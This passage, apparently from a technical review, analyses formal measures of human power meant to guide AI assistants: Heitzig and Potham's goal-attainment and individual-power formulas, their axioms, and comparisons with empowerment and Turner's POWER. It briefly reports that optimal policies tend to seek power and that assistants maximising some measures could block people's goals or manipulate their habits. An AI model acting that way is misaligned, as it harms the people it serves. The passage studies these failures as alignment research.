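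C6 closely resembles the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which deals with choices between lotteries. Heitzig and Potham treat the values of C in the next state as lottery prizes and apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the central theorem of that theory. They conclude that, before the goal holds or the world ends, C(s, g) must equal F(expected value of f(C(s′, g))) for some continuous, increasing functions f and F. The only other requirements are that F(f(0)) is 0 and F(f(1)) is below 1.

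The axioms thus establish that C comes from an average over next states, but not that it is a discounted probability. To get that, Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest functions available, an f that leaves its input unchanged and an F that multiplies by γ_h. For a lock that opens half the time and leads straight to the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, these functions give a C of 0.45. If f instead squares its input and F takes the square root and multiplies by 0.9, C is 0.64. If f takes the square root and F squares and multiplies by 0.9, C is about 0.23. All three versions satisfy the six axioms, but they treat risk differently.

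Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms to settle the matter. Some were hard to defend without already assuming a theory of rational choice. Others concerned what should happen when a designer describes the same world in more detail, and would have needed complicated notation. They decided it was "more honest to make a pragmatic choice". The simple form has two advantages. People can understand a discounted probability, and the attitude to risk stays in the reliability exponent instead of being split between two formulas.

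C still depends on how finely a model divides an activity into steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, C for the walk to the garden drops to 0.73 with three steps and to 0.53 with six. A designer who refines a model has to adjust the discount factor to match, or the person will seem to have lost ability.

C3 implies discounting, because γ_h must be below 1 for a goal that will certainly hold tomorrow to score less than one that holds today. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement and allow a discount factor of 1. This works because they consider only a fixed number of steps. With that factor, C is the probability of success within those steps, as in the two-button example.

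### The circle between ability and policy

The agent chooses its policy to increase people's power, which it calculates from C. But C depends on the agent's policy, so the agent seems to have to know its policy before it can choose it.

Heitzig and Potham escape this circle by assuming a world with a finite number of states that never returns to an earlier state. The agent can then start at the end and work backwards:

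1. In every final state, C is 1 or 0 for each goal, so the agent can calculate people's power there.
2. In a state one step earlier, the agent scores each of its possible actions by the long-term power in the states that action could lead to. These scores determine its policy in that state.
3. It uses this policy to calculate C for every goal in the same state, and from C it calculates people's power.
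4. It moves back another step and repeats the process.

This procedure isn't circular, because an action's score includes only later states. But the agent therefore ignores how its choice affects the person's ability in the current state. In the two-button example, suppose the person has just pressed an unlabelled button. Doing A and doing B each lead to a final state in which one goal holds, which is worth 0 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one the person hoped for. A commitment solves this problem because the agent makes it earlier, when the score still includes the person's ability to get the right task.

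Heitzig and Potham note that their agent faces a case of *performative reinforcement learning*, in which a policy changes the environment or rewards by which it is judged. Research on this subject distinguishes a *stable* policy, which is the best response to the conditions it creates, from an *optimal* policy, which is the best once the agent also accounts for how each alternative would change those conditions. Working backwards gives a stable policy if the agent always picks the highest-scoring action, but not necessarily an optimal one, as the indifference after the button press shows.

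If the world can return to earlier states, there is no last step to start from, so the agent has to look for a policy and a set of C values that are consistent with each other. There may be several such combinations. Suppose a robot can turn a crank that very occasionally opens a stuck gate. Both persisting and giving up could be consistent policies. If the robot is going to keep trying, people in the hall have good prospects, which gives it a reason to stay and keep trying. If it is going to give up, their prospects in the hall are poor, which gives it a reason to leave at once. Heitzig and Potham conjectured in 2025 that their method of starting from random choice would single out one solution in such worlds too, but they did not prove it.

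There may also be no single stable policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies agents that instead draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each run. Mandal proves that when the agent's policy changes the probabilities of moving between states, there are some worlds where no mixture is close to stable, meaning some other policy would do clearly better under the conditions the mixture creates. When the policy changes only the rewards, Mandal's algorithm gets as close to stability as desired.

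Heitzig and Potham's agent seems to belong to this easier case. Since the assumed human policy does not respond to the agent's current policy, changing the agent's policy changes people's power but not the consequences of any given combination of actions. Mandal's result therefore suggests that a stable mixture can be reached even in a world with loops, at least for the version of long-term power that the agent can calculate step by step. A mixture would be an awkward solution for an agent that is supposed to be predictable, since people would not know which policy it had drawn.

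A designer can avoid the problem by including the time in every state and setting a final deadline. The hall at noon and the hall at one o'clock then count as different states, and the world never returns to either. This multiplies the number of states, and the deadline can affect the answer, as it did for the visitor at the stiff lock.

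## From many goals to one number

C describes one goal at a time, but most of the agent's actions affect several goals, often in opposite directions. A robot that stops to unlock the garden may have no time left to unlock the library. To compare its actions, the agent has to combine a person's C for every possible goal into one number. Heitzig and Potham call this number individual power, I, and measure it in bits:

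I(s) = log₂ (sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all possible goals g)

The reliability exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2.

If a person can reach k goals for certain and no others, the sum is k and I is log₂ k, so two certain goals give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. When success is uncertain, the sum acts as an effective number of goals. At the fork behind the locked door, C for the garden was 0.855. If it is the same for the kitchen and the library, the three squares add up to 2.19 and the visitor has 1.13 bits, compared with 1.58 if all three rooms were certain. At the locked door, with a robot that will turn the key, C is 0.73 for each room and the visitor has 0.68 bits. If the robot instead throws the key away half the time, I falls to −1.32 bits. I is negative when the sum is less than 1, its value for one certain goal.

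The exponent ζ gives extra weight to certainty. A choice between two doors, each leading to a known room, is worth 1 bit. Suppose a visitor instead chooses between two coin tosses, one for the garden or the kitchen and the other for the library or the cellar. Whichever of the four rooms they want, they can pick the right coin and get there half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is worth 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both choices would be worth 1 bit.

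### Seven axioms

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose most of this formula for convenience. In 2026, they derived it from seven axioms:

- **I1, neutrality.** I depends only on how many goals have each value of C, not on which goals they are.
- **I2, monotonicity.** I changes continuously with C and rises whenever C rises for any goal.
- **I3, independence.** If a goal has the same C in two situations, that shared value does not affect which situation gives the person more power.
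- **I4, unreachable goals.** Adding a goal that the person cannot reach leaves I unchanged.
- **I5, reliability preference.** Moving some C from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises I.
- **I6, delay invariance.** Multiplying every C by the same discount factor does not change which of two situations gives the person more power.
- **I7, additivity.** Suppose a person acts in two separate worlds at once, and each of their goals combines one goal from each world. Then I for the whole is the sum of I for the parts.

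By a 1959 theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, the first four axioms imply that the agent must transform each C by some increasing function f, add up the results and transform the total. The sum comes mainly from independence, while neutrality makes f the same for every goal. I5 then requires f to curve upwards, so that a given increase in C counts for more the closer C is to 1.

I6 implies the power law. Only powers, negative powers and logarithms keep their rankings when every C shrinks by the same factor. Some goals are always out of reach, so the function must be defined at C = 0. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined there, which leaves only C^ζ. Because the function curves upward, ζ must be greater than 1.

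I7 requires the logarithm. If a visitor has two guaranteed options in one world and four in another, they have eight combinations. The base-2 logarithm turns this product into a sum, so 1 bit and 2 bits add up to 3 bits. The axioms do not determine the value of ζ.

Two steps of this derivation need repair. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, which keeps the sum above zero. At least one C is then always 1, so no situation has every C discounted, and I6 as written never applies. Restating I6 for goals that do not yet hold would restore the power law. The requirement also rules out negative power, but several of Heitzig and Potham's examples drop it by starting in a state that belongs to no goal. The 2025 version required only that every possible course of events reach some goal, which keeps the sum positive and still allows negative power.

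The proof for I7 assumes that C for a combined goal is the product of the two separate values, but this rule fails with discounting. If each of two goals is certain to hold at the next step and the discount factor is 0.9, C is 0.9 for each. Both goals are met at the same step, so C for the pair is also 0.9, not the product, 0.81. The error matters little, because taking a logarithm changes the unit but not the ranking of one person's situations. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham themselves called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary".

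### A preference for sure things

I5 has more serious consequences. Suppose a visitor reaches the garden with probability 0.9 and the library with probability 0.1. The robot can ensure that the visitor reaches the garden by blocking the way to the library. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.82 to 1, so the robot gains by taking away the visitor's only chance of reaching the library.

Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom by comparing two certain outcomes with two coin tosses, and most people would say that the certain outcomes give more power. But a visitor who is equally likely to want any of the four rooms succeeds half the time either way. The coins give them an even chance of getting the room they want, while the doors make them certain to succeed if they want one of the two rooms on offer and certain to fail otherwise. The benefit of I5 is therefore that people know in advance what they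 can have, so they can make plans and perhaps choose their goals accordingly. It doesn't make them succeed more often. Knowing in advance helps someone who would be happy with several rooms much more than someone who needs the library.

I5 also rewards predictability even when the person has no choice. If the robot carries the visitor to one of four rooms at random, C is 0.25 for each room and I is −2 bits. If it always carries them to the garden, I is 0.

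Heitzig and Potham build their main argument for ζ = 2 on this difference. They consider k possible outcomes and three situations:

| Situation | Who has power | I |
|---|---|---|
| The person can bring about any outcome for certain | The person | log₂ k |
| One outcome is certain whatever the person does | Nobody | 0 |
| Every outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does | Nature | (1 − ζ) log₂ k |

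The paper suggests that complete control by nature should score as far below zero as complete control by the person scores above it, which holds only if ζ is 2. At that value, the formula also has a simpler link to channel capacity. If the person has no influence, *I* is then minus the *collision entropy* of the outcomes, a standard measure of uncertainty based on the chance that two independent draws match.

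These arguments appeal to neatness and don't show that people would accept the trade-offs that ζ = 2 implies. A larger ζ would put even more weight on certainty. The choice of ζ matters in practice when the robot has to decide how many options to offer.

### How many options to offer

Suppose the robot can give a person a menu of any length k, where each option leads for certain to a different goal. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, so they pick the option they want with this probability:

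p = exp(β_h) / (exp(β_h) + k − 1)

A longer menu covers more goals but causes more mistakes. The effective number of goals is k · p^ζ, which is highest when k is about (exp(β_h) − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β_h at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has 19 options:

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted option | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 per cent | 1.8 |
| 19 | 53 per cent | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17 per cent | 1.5 |

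Heitzig and Potham present this as evidence that their agent will avoid overwhelming people. But with the menu the agent rates highest, the person gets the wrong thing nearly half the time. More careful people do no better, because the agent gives them longer menus. With β_h at 7, the highest-rated menu has about 1,100 options and the success rate is 50 per cent. For large β_h, the success rate with the highest-rated menu is close to 1 − 1/ζ, so the exponent ζ in effect sets the error rate. With β_h back at 3, raising ζ to 5 would shorten that menu to five options.

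Whether a success rate of one half is acceptable depends on what happens to people whose option is missing. If someone is equally likely to want any of the 19 things, the full menu gives them what they want 53 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a menu of five of those things. If ζ were 1, so that only this average success counted, longer menus would always be better. A high error rate may be fine for choosing music, where the person can choose again, but would be alarming for choosing medicine. C treats these errors alike, because every wrong pick scores zero for the wanted goal, however harmful it is. The harm can affect the robot's decision only if it reduces the person's power later.

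The Boltzmann rule probably makes long menus look worse than they are, since few people reading a list of 19 dishes order the wrong one half the time. Grouping the options also helps. Suppose the robot offers five categories with five options each, the visitor follows the Boltzmann rule at both stages with β_h at 3, and there is no discounting. Within the right category, they pick the option they want with probability 0.834. The right category therefore scores 0.834 instead of 1 at the first stage, and they pick it with probability exp(3 × 0.834) / (exp(3 × 0.834) + 4), or 0.753. They get the option they want out of 25 with probability 0.753 × 0.834, or 0.63, which gives 3.3 bits. A robot that could design the menu as well as set its length would therefore have a reason to group the options.

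### Splitting one goal into many

The hardest objection to I is that it depends on how the designer lists the goals. Suppose the robot has time to unlock either the garden, or both the kitchen and the library. If each room is one goal, the garden is worth 0 bits and the other two rooms together are worth 1 bit, so the robot unlocks the kitchen and the library. If the designer replaces "being in the garden" with ten goals, one for each bench, the garden is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The robot then unlocks the garden instead, even though the building and the visitor haven't changed.

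Trivial goals also count as much as vital ones. If the robot can put either a needed medicine or eight ornaments within the visitor's reach, the ornaments add eight to the sum and the medicine adds one. The measure may capture part of the medicine's importance through later power, since a person who dies can reach nothing afterwards. But some goals matter a great deal without leading to anything else. Seeing a dying friend once more, for example, counts the same as moving a vase to the left side of a shelf.

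Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, through error or manipulation. They note that some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader.

### Making every state a goal

One of their replies is to do without a separate list and make each state of the world model a goal. This works best if the world is a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The agent can then calculate I without going through the goals one by one:

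2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ × (sum of p(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′) over the possible next states s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if they try. The left side is the effective number of goals, and the 1 counts the state the person is already in. A final state therefore has an effective number of 1.

Suppose a hall leads to three rooms, and a visitor enters the room they want with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9 and ζ is 2. Each room then contributes 0.9² × 0.95², or 0.73, to the effective number for the hall, which is 1 + 3 × 0.73 = 3.19. In bits, this is log₂ 3.19 = 1.67.

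This removes one opportunity for manipulation, because nobody can add a favourite goal without changing the world model, but it doesn't solve the splitting problem. If the model also describes the garden's ten benches, and the visitor can reach each one from the garden with probability 0.95, the effective number for the garden rises from 1 to 8.31 and the hall's power rises from 1.67 to 3.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham warned of this problem in 2025, saying that single-state goals would not behave well as a designer refined the model.

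If several paths can lead to the same state, the formula counts each path as a separate goal. Ten two-way forks in a row that each rejoin give 1,024 routes to one garden, which count as 1,024 goals. The sum may also grow without limit in a world with loops. If a visitor always has two certain moves, the discount factor is 0.9 and ζ is 2, each further step multiplies the discounted count of futures by 2 × 0.9², or 1.62, because the number of paths grows faster than discounting shrinks their contributions.

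### Counting options and valuing them

Economists had met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They asked which of two *opportunity sets*, sets of options from which a person may choose one, offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one answer, the "naive" rule of counting the options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates the axioms and gives a short proof. The axioms are:

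- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, does not change which offers more freedom.

Together they imply that all sets of the same size rank equally, and that a set ranks above any smaller set it contains. Five options therefore rank above three unrelated ones, because any three of the five rank equally with the unrelated three and below the full five.

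When every goal is either certain or impossible, I ranks situations exactly as the counting rule does. Heitzig and Potham add the degrees in between. Foster reports that Walter Bossert criticised the counting rule for assuming that people fully control their choices and never get an option by accident. Foster also conjectured that similar axioms would lead to a sum of transformed values if options could belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. The first part of Heitzig and Potham's derivation comes very close to this, with C as the degree, although their 2026 paper cites neither Pattanaik and Xu nor Foster.

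Foster then weakened the axioms one at a time to see which was responsible for the counting rule. If adding a second option need not increase freedom, the only other possible ranking is one in which all sets tie. If adding an option to two sets may also turn a strict ranking into a tie, the new rankings count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. As long as all single options are equal, counting in some form is the only alternative to a universal tie. Foster concludes that this equality is the key assumption, and its counterpart in Heitzig and Potham's list is neutrality.

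Amartya Sen, whose capability approach inspired Heitzig and Potham, rejected that equality. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he argued that anyone who combines a person's capabilities into one measure has to weight them, and that the weighting is "inescapably evaluational". In 1990 he replied to Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, published in the same journal issue as their paper. In an example that Foster adapts from one Sen published that year, the counting rule ranks a set with a great, a terrific and a wonderful option equal to a set with a bad, an awful and a dismal one.

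Sen thought that options other than the best one also matter. In the 1987 lecture, he pointed out that someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Taking away that option is a real loss even to a person who would not have used it. The measure I reflects this, since it falls when someone loses an option they would have rejected, but it conflicts with his view on weighting. Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid judgements about which capabilities matter, but giving every goal a weight of one is also such a judgement.

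Another objection is that counting options ignores how similar they are. Foster mentions a proposal by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert to look at how different the options are from one another instead of how many there are. Nine more benches in the same garden would then add little to the first. Heitzig and Potham can't adopt this without giving up independence, because the value of a tenth bench would depend on whether the visitor could already reach the other nine.

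### Weighting the goals

The economists also considered people whose future preferences are unknown, as they are to Heitzig and Potham's agent. Economists normally value a set of options by its best option alone when a person's preferences are fixed and known, but more options are useful when those preferences are still open, because the person may later want something different.

*Notes on Effective Freedom* treats one set of options as offering at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a film fan who on some nights wants dancing and on others wants fights. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting is better for her than a choice between two mixed films, whatever her mood. Under a rule that only counts options, the two choices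 would offer equal freedom.

This method needs no probabilities, and it can rank one good medicine above eight ornaments if every preference under consideration does so. But if the agent allows for the possibility that a healthy visitor would prefer an ornament, the method ranks neither set above the other. An agent that has to act needs a way to choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar complaint in 1995, and proposed assigning a probability to each possible preference and averaging the value of the best option under each. If all rankings of the options are equally likely and the value of an option is the number of options it matches or beats, Arrow's method gives the same ranking as counting. Counting is therefore the extreme case in which nothing is known about what the person might want.

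Heitzig and Potham's other reply resembles Arrow's. They suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, which gives:

I(s) = log₂ (sum of w(g) · C(s, g)^ζ over all possible goals g)

The weights w(g) add up to 1. If ζ were 1, the sum would be the discounted probability that the person gets what they want. Arrow's measure gives the same result for a perfectly rational person if reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. With ζ above 1, the agent would prefer certainty of reaching some goals to moderate chances of reaching many.

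Weights can solve the splitting problem. If the designer divides the garden's weight of one third equally among ten benches, each bench gets one thirtieth, and the total stays the same as long as C does. But the designer has to recognise that the ten benches are variants of one goal. If the designer gives equal weight to every entry on the new list, the garden's share rises from one third to ten twelfths.

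The probability that someone has a goal is also a poor guide to its importance. A visitor might want an ornament every week and need the medicine once in ten years, so an agent that weighted goals by how often people have them would give the medicine even less weight than the original formula does. Weighting goals by importance would require someone to judge how much each one matters, which is the kind of judgement Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid. They value C partly because it always lies between 0 and 1, which stops any goal from dominating the rest with an enormous value. The same limit stops the medicine from counting for more than an ornament. Importance weights would remove that limit, and whoever set them could steer the agent towards the goals they favoured.

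## Other measures of control, and whose behaviour each assumes

Individual power, I, depends on a list of possible goals and a model of what the person would do to pursue each one. Other measures of control omit one or both. They differ in whether they involve goals and in what they assume the person and the agent do.

A switch with two positions, one for the garden and one for the kitchen, shows how much they can differ. When a visitor sets it, a cart takes them to the chosen place 90 per cent of the time and to the other 10 per cent. Without discounting, a visitor who always sets the switch for the place they want has a C of 0.9 for each place. With ζ at 2, I is then log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. With ζ at 1, it would be 0.85 bits.

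### Channel-capacity empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for one measure of how well placed any organism is. They argued that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person by giving each more options. Counting the available actions would be a poor measure of options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have many. They therefore treated the link between action and result as a communication channel, in which the action is the message sent and the later state of the actor's sensors is the message received.

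The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S′ is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

MI(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. If the visitor uses both positions of the switch equally often, an observer who can't see the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about where the visitor will end up. An observer who can see it still has 0.47 bits, because some trips go wrong. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits.

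Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the *channel capacity*, the highest mutual information that any set of action probabilities can give. For the switch, equal probabilities are best and give a capacity of 0.53 bits. Over several steps, the channel's input is a whole sequence of actions.

Empowerment involves no goals and doesn't predict what the person will do. It assumes that they are free to perform any sequence of actions, and it assigns probabilities to those sequences only to calculate a score for the situation, using the probabilities that maximise the measure. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that even an actor driven by its own empowerment does not choose its actions according to those probabilities. For example, it might want to have the option of jumping off a cliff but never use it.

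Salge and Polani (2017) proposed in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot could act to increase a human's channel capacity. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks the human's path but cannot harm the robot. The human's capacity is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when the robot gets in the way right beside the human. The calculation treats the robot as part of the human's surroundings, so the designer has to assume something about the robot's later actions, as with C. The robot also has to know what the human can do and perceive.

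Salge and Polani suggest a second quantity, *transfer empowerment*, which is the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that reacts reliably to the human's actions will score well on it, and the human can then learn to direct the robot with gestures. But the reactions only have to be consistent, even if they aren't the ones the human wants or expects.

Channel capacity also doesn't depend on what the person knows. In the two-button example, a robot with a secret plan for each button already gives the person a capacity of 1 bit. Committing to labels leaves the capacity unchanged but raises I from −1 bit to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximising capacity would therefore have no reason to make commitments. It would also offer as many options as possible. The menu of 100 options has a capacity of 6.6 bits, although I is only 1.5 bits for a person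 with β_h at 3.

*Active Inference* (2026) separates *objective* empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the effects the actor believes they have. A person who thinks either unlabelled button could do either task has a subjective empowerment of 0, and correct labels raise it to 1 bit. But a false label on a dead button would have the same effect if the person believed it. C avoids this problem because the agent calculates it from its own predictions, not the person's.

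### Effective empowerment

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses it partly because an assistant can observe what someone does, but not what they would do under a more powerful policy. The paper computes a discounted sum over time of the information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the information between a person's next few actions and the state that follows.

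Suppose a visitor goes to the garden every day because they like it there. Their action never varies, so it carries no information, and their effective empowerment is zero. I is unaffected, since they would reach the kitchen nine times out of ten if they wanted to. The table compares four visitors who use the same switch, with all values in bits:

| Visitor | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | I with ζ = 1 | I with ζ = 2 |
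|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants each room half the time and chooses correctly | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Always wants the garden, but would choose correctly for either room | 0.53 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Always chooses the garden, whatever they want | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Chooses at random, whatever they want | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | −1 |

The visitor who chooses at random has the most effective empowerment the switch allows. An agent that could influence people's habits might therefore raise its score by making a contented visitor choose more randomly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal as "opposite activities", because maximising the information requires random choices, which someone pursuing a goal avoids.

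I separates the contented visitor from the one who would choose the garden whatever they wanted. This seems right, but the separation comes entirely from the agent's model. Both visitors do the same thing every day, so nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour. If the model wrongly predicts that the second visitor would choose correctly, the agent will credit them with an ability they don't have.

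Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with channel capacity. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two people in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and write that the person with the key has more of it even if they choose not to leave. But under their formula, a key that the person never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment, though it does add to channel capacity.

Myers and colleagues also relate effective empowerment to the reward a person gets. They assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, and that every state is reachable. Over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward is at least (e/β) × √E, where E is the effective empowerment, e is about 2.72 and β is the person's rationality parameter. This is a reason to think that an agent can help people without a list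 of their goals. But the proof depends on the even spread of reward functions, which is close to giving every goal equal weight. For a given E, the bound also guarantees less reward to a more rational person.

### When individual power exceeds channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that I is at least as large as channel capacity under these conditions:

- The person makes a single choice.
- Each possible outcome is one goal, and there are no other goals.
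- ζ is 1.
- The person is perfectly rational.

The proof uses a reference distribution that gives each outcome a probability proportional to the best chance any action gives it. For the switch, each room gets one half. When the visitor chooses the garden, the garden is 1.8 times as likely as in the reference distribution, and the kitchen is 0.2 times as likely. The channel capacity can't exceed the largest average logarithm of these ratios under any one action, which is 0.53 here. No ratio can exceed the sum of the best chances for all the outcomes, which is 1.8 here, so the capacity can't exceed the logarithm of that sum, which is I, or 0.85.

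The inequality can fail without the condition about goals. Suppose that failed trips leave the visitor in the hall instead of the wrong room. The capacity rises to 0.9 bits, since a failure no longer looks like a successful trip to the other room. If only the two rooms are goals, I stays at 0.85 bits, so the inequality fails. It holds again if staying in the hall is also a goal. A visitor who wants to stay succeeds one time in ten, so the sum of C rises to 1.9 and I rises to 0.93 bits.

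For ζ above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove only that I is at least as large as a reduced capacity, calculated by subtracting (ζ − 1) × H(S′ | A) from the mutual information before maximising. At their preferred value of ζ = 2, I can be lower than the ordinary capacity. For example, if the switch works 70 per cent of the time, the capacity is 0.12 bits and I is −0.03 bits.

The inequality also fails for an error-prone person, because mistakes reduce I but not capacity. If the visitor sets the original switch correctly with probability r, C is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) for each room. With ζ = 1, I falls below the capacity of 0.53 bits once r is less than about 0.78. Under the Boltzmann rule, r is that low when β_h is below about 1.6. At β_h = 0, the visitor chooses at random and I is 0.

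Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, which does allow for mistakes. They introduce *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the goals don't overlap and are equally likely, goal revelation has a lower bound that rises with I, and channel capacity is at least as large as goal revelation. For the visitor who always sets the switch correctly, an I of 0.85 bits guarantees 0.53 bits of capacity, which is the switch's full capacity. A person who can reach many goals must therefore have a good deal of influence, though influence doesn't guarantee that they can reach any goals.

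### Influence over things nobody wants

Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in the dark but can produce a flash and see it. If evolution maximised channel capacity, the animal would keep both the flash and its eyes, whether or not flashing was useful.

The same feature could make an assistant harmful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four rooms they might want to enter, seven switches that affect none of their goals, and three steps to act. A robot can either let the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. With the switches working, capacity is 9 bits, because the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven switches or wait) and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9. With the rooms open, capacity is 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised capacity would keep all four rooms closed. C is 0 for every goal when the rooms are blocked,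 but 1 for every goal when they are open, with I at 2 bits.

Effective empowerment can avoid this mistake. People who want to enter the rooms have no reason to touch the switches, so the switches generate no information under the policies those people follow. If the four goals are equally common, open rooms generate 2 bits.

Neither measure would change if someone swapped the results of the garden switch while visitors carried on as before, although C would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 for both rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a measure cannot guarantee any level of C if it ignores which result belongs to which goal. They also mention an earlier remedy by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, who added a second information term in their work on assistive interfaces. This remedy assumes that people give more erratic commands when an interface is unintuitive.

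These failures come from designed examples, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random situations. In each, a perfectly rational person chose one of eight actions, and there were five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, and ζ was 1. Capacity averaged 0.59 bits and I averaged 1.23 bits. They divided the situations into groups of 50 and ranked those in each group by capacity and by the floor that rises with I. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Capacity is therefore a rough guide to I even when nothing in the world is irrelevant to the person's goals.

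### What the information measures do better

Channel capacity needs no list of goals, so nobody can steer the agent by adding their preferred goals to one. It still depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the feeling in the hands counts, but not if only the visible page does.

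Capacity also doesn't change when a world model lists one action several times, because the duplicates have no separate effect. By contrast, if the model lists ten places to wait as separate actions, C falls for a visitor who follows the Boltzmann rule and wants to open a door.

Adding chance details to the model doesn't change the capacity either. Suppose a visitor can reach either the garden or the kitchen with certainty, which is worth 1 bit on either measure. The designer then adds to the model which of ten garden benches is in the shade. The visitor has no influence over this, so the capacity is still 1 bit. But if every final state is a goal, the garden becomes ten goals with a C of 0.1 each. With ζ at 2, these together add 0.1 to the kitchen's 1, and I drops to 0.14 bits.

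The measure I can also count outcomes that would happen anyway. Suppose the possible goals include ten, such as being warm, dry or indoors, that all hold in the hall whatever the visitor does. C is 1 for each of the ten, so I is 3.3 bits even for a visitor with no choices. The channel capacity for that visitor is zero, as it should be. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested choosing goals so that every course of events meets exactly one of them, which prevents this overcounting. Their 2026 axioms allow goals to overlap.

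The information measures need a simpler model of the person, or none. Channel capacity can be computed from the available actions and their effects alone. Estimating effective empowerment requires records of what people do, but not of the goals behind their actions. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may find it hard to observe those actions. Computing I, by contrast, requires knowing what each person would do to pursue goals they may never have had.

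Ease of calculation is a less clear advantage. Mutual information is concave in the action probabilities, so a search that can find no local improvement has found the channel capacity, and an algorithm from 1972 does this reliably. Heitzig and Potham were therefore wrong to write in 2025 that channel capacity is harder to find than a goal-directed policy because the maximisation is non-convex and a search could settle on a solution that isn't the best. The calculation is difficult because the number of action sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps. Du and colleagues, whose block-moving agent helped a person without guessing their goal, avoided that calculation by measuring how widely the person's final positions would vary if they moved at random. Their agent therefore assumed a person who acted randomly, rather than one who could choose the best probabilities or was pursuing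 a goal.

### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different route in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure how much reward an actor could earn on average if it had a randomly chosen reward function and then acted optimally for it. They call this quantity POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over possible reward functions R

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the actor can no longer affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single step's reward.

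Suppose the switch takes a visitor to a room where they stay permanently, and each room is worth an independent random amount between 0 and 1 per step. On average, the better room is worth 2/3 and the worse one 1/3. An optimal visitor gets the better room 90 per cent of the time, so POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.63. With a broken switch, POWER would be 0.5.

If one randomly chosen room is instead worth 1 and the other 0, POWER is 0.9, the average C of a perfectly rational visitor. In this case, when ζ is 1, I is the logarithm of the product of POWER and the number of goals. POWER therefore involves goals in much the same way as I does, but its goals can be richer, because a reward function can rank many outcomes rather than just divide them into success and failure.

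The two measures differ mainly in what they assume about people. The actor in the 2021 paper is an AI agent, and the paper proves that optimal policies tend to keep its POWER high. A designer could calculate POWER for a person by treating the agent's policy as part of the person's surroundings. That would assume the person acts optimally for every possible reward and therefore already knows what each unlabelled button does. Labels would again make no difference, and a menu of 100 options would score higher than a menu of 19.

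### Measuring what the agent could still do

Two other measures come from research on side effects, which aims to stop an agent from doing unintended damage while it pursues a task. Both penalize the agent for changing what it could do later.

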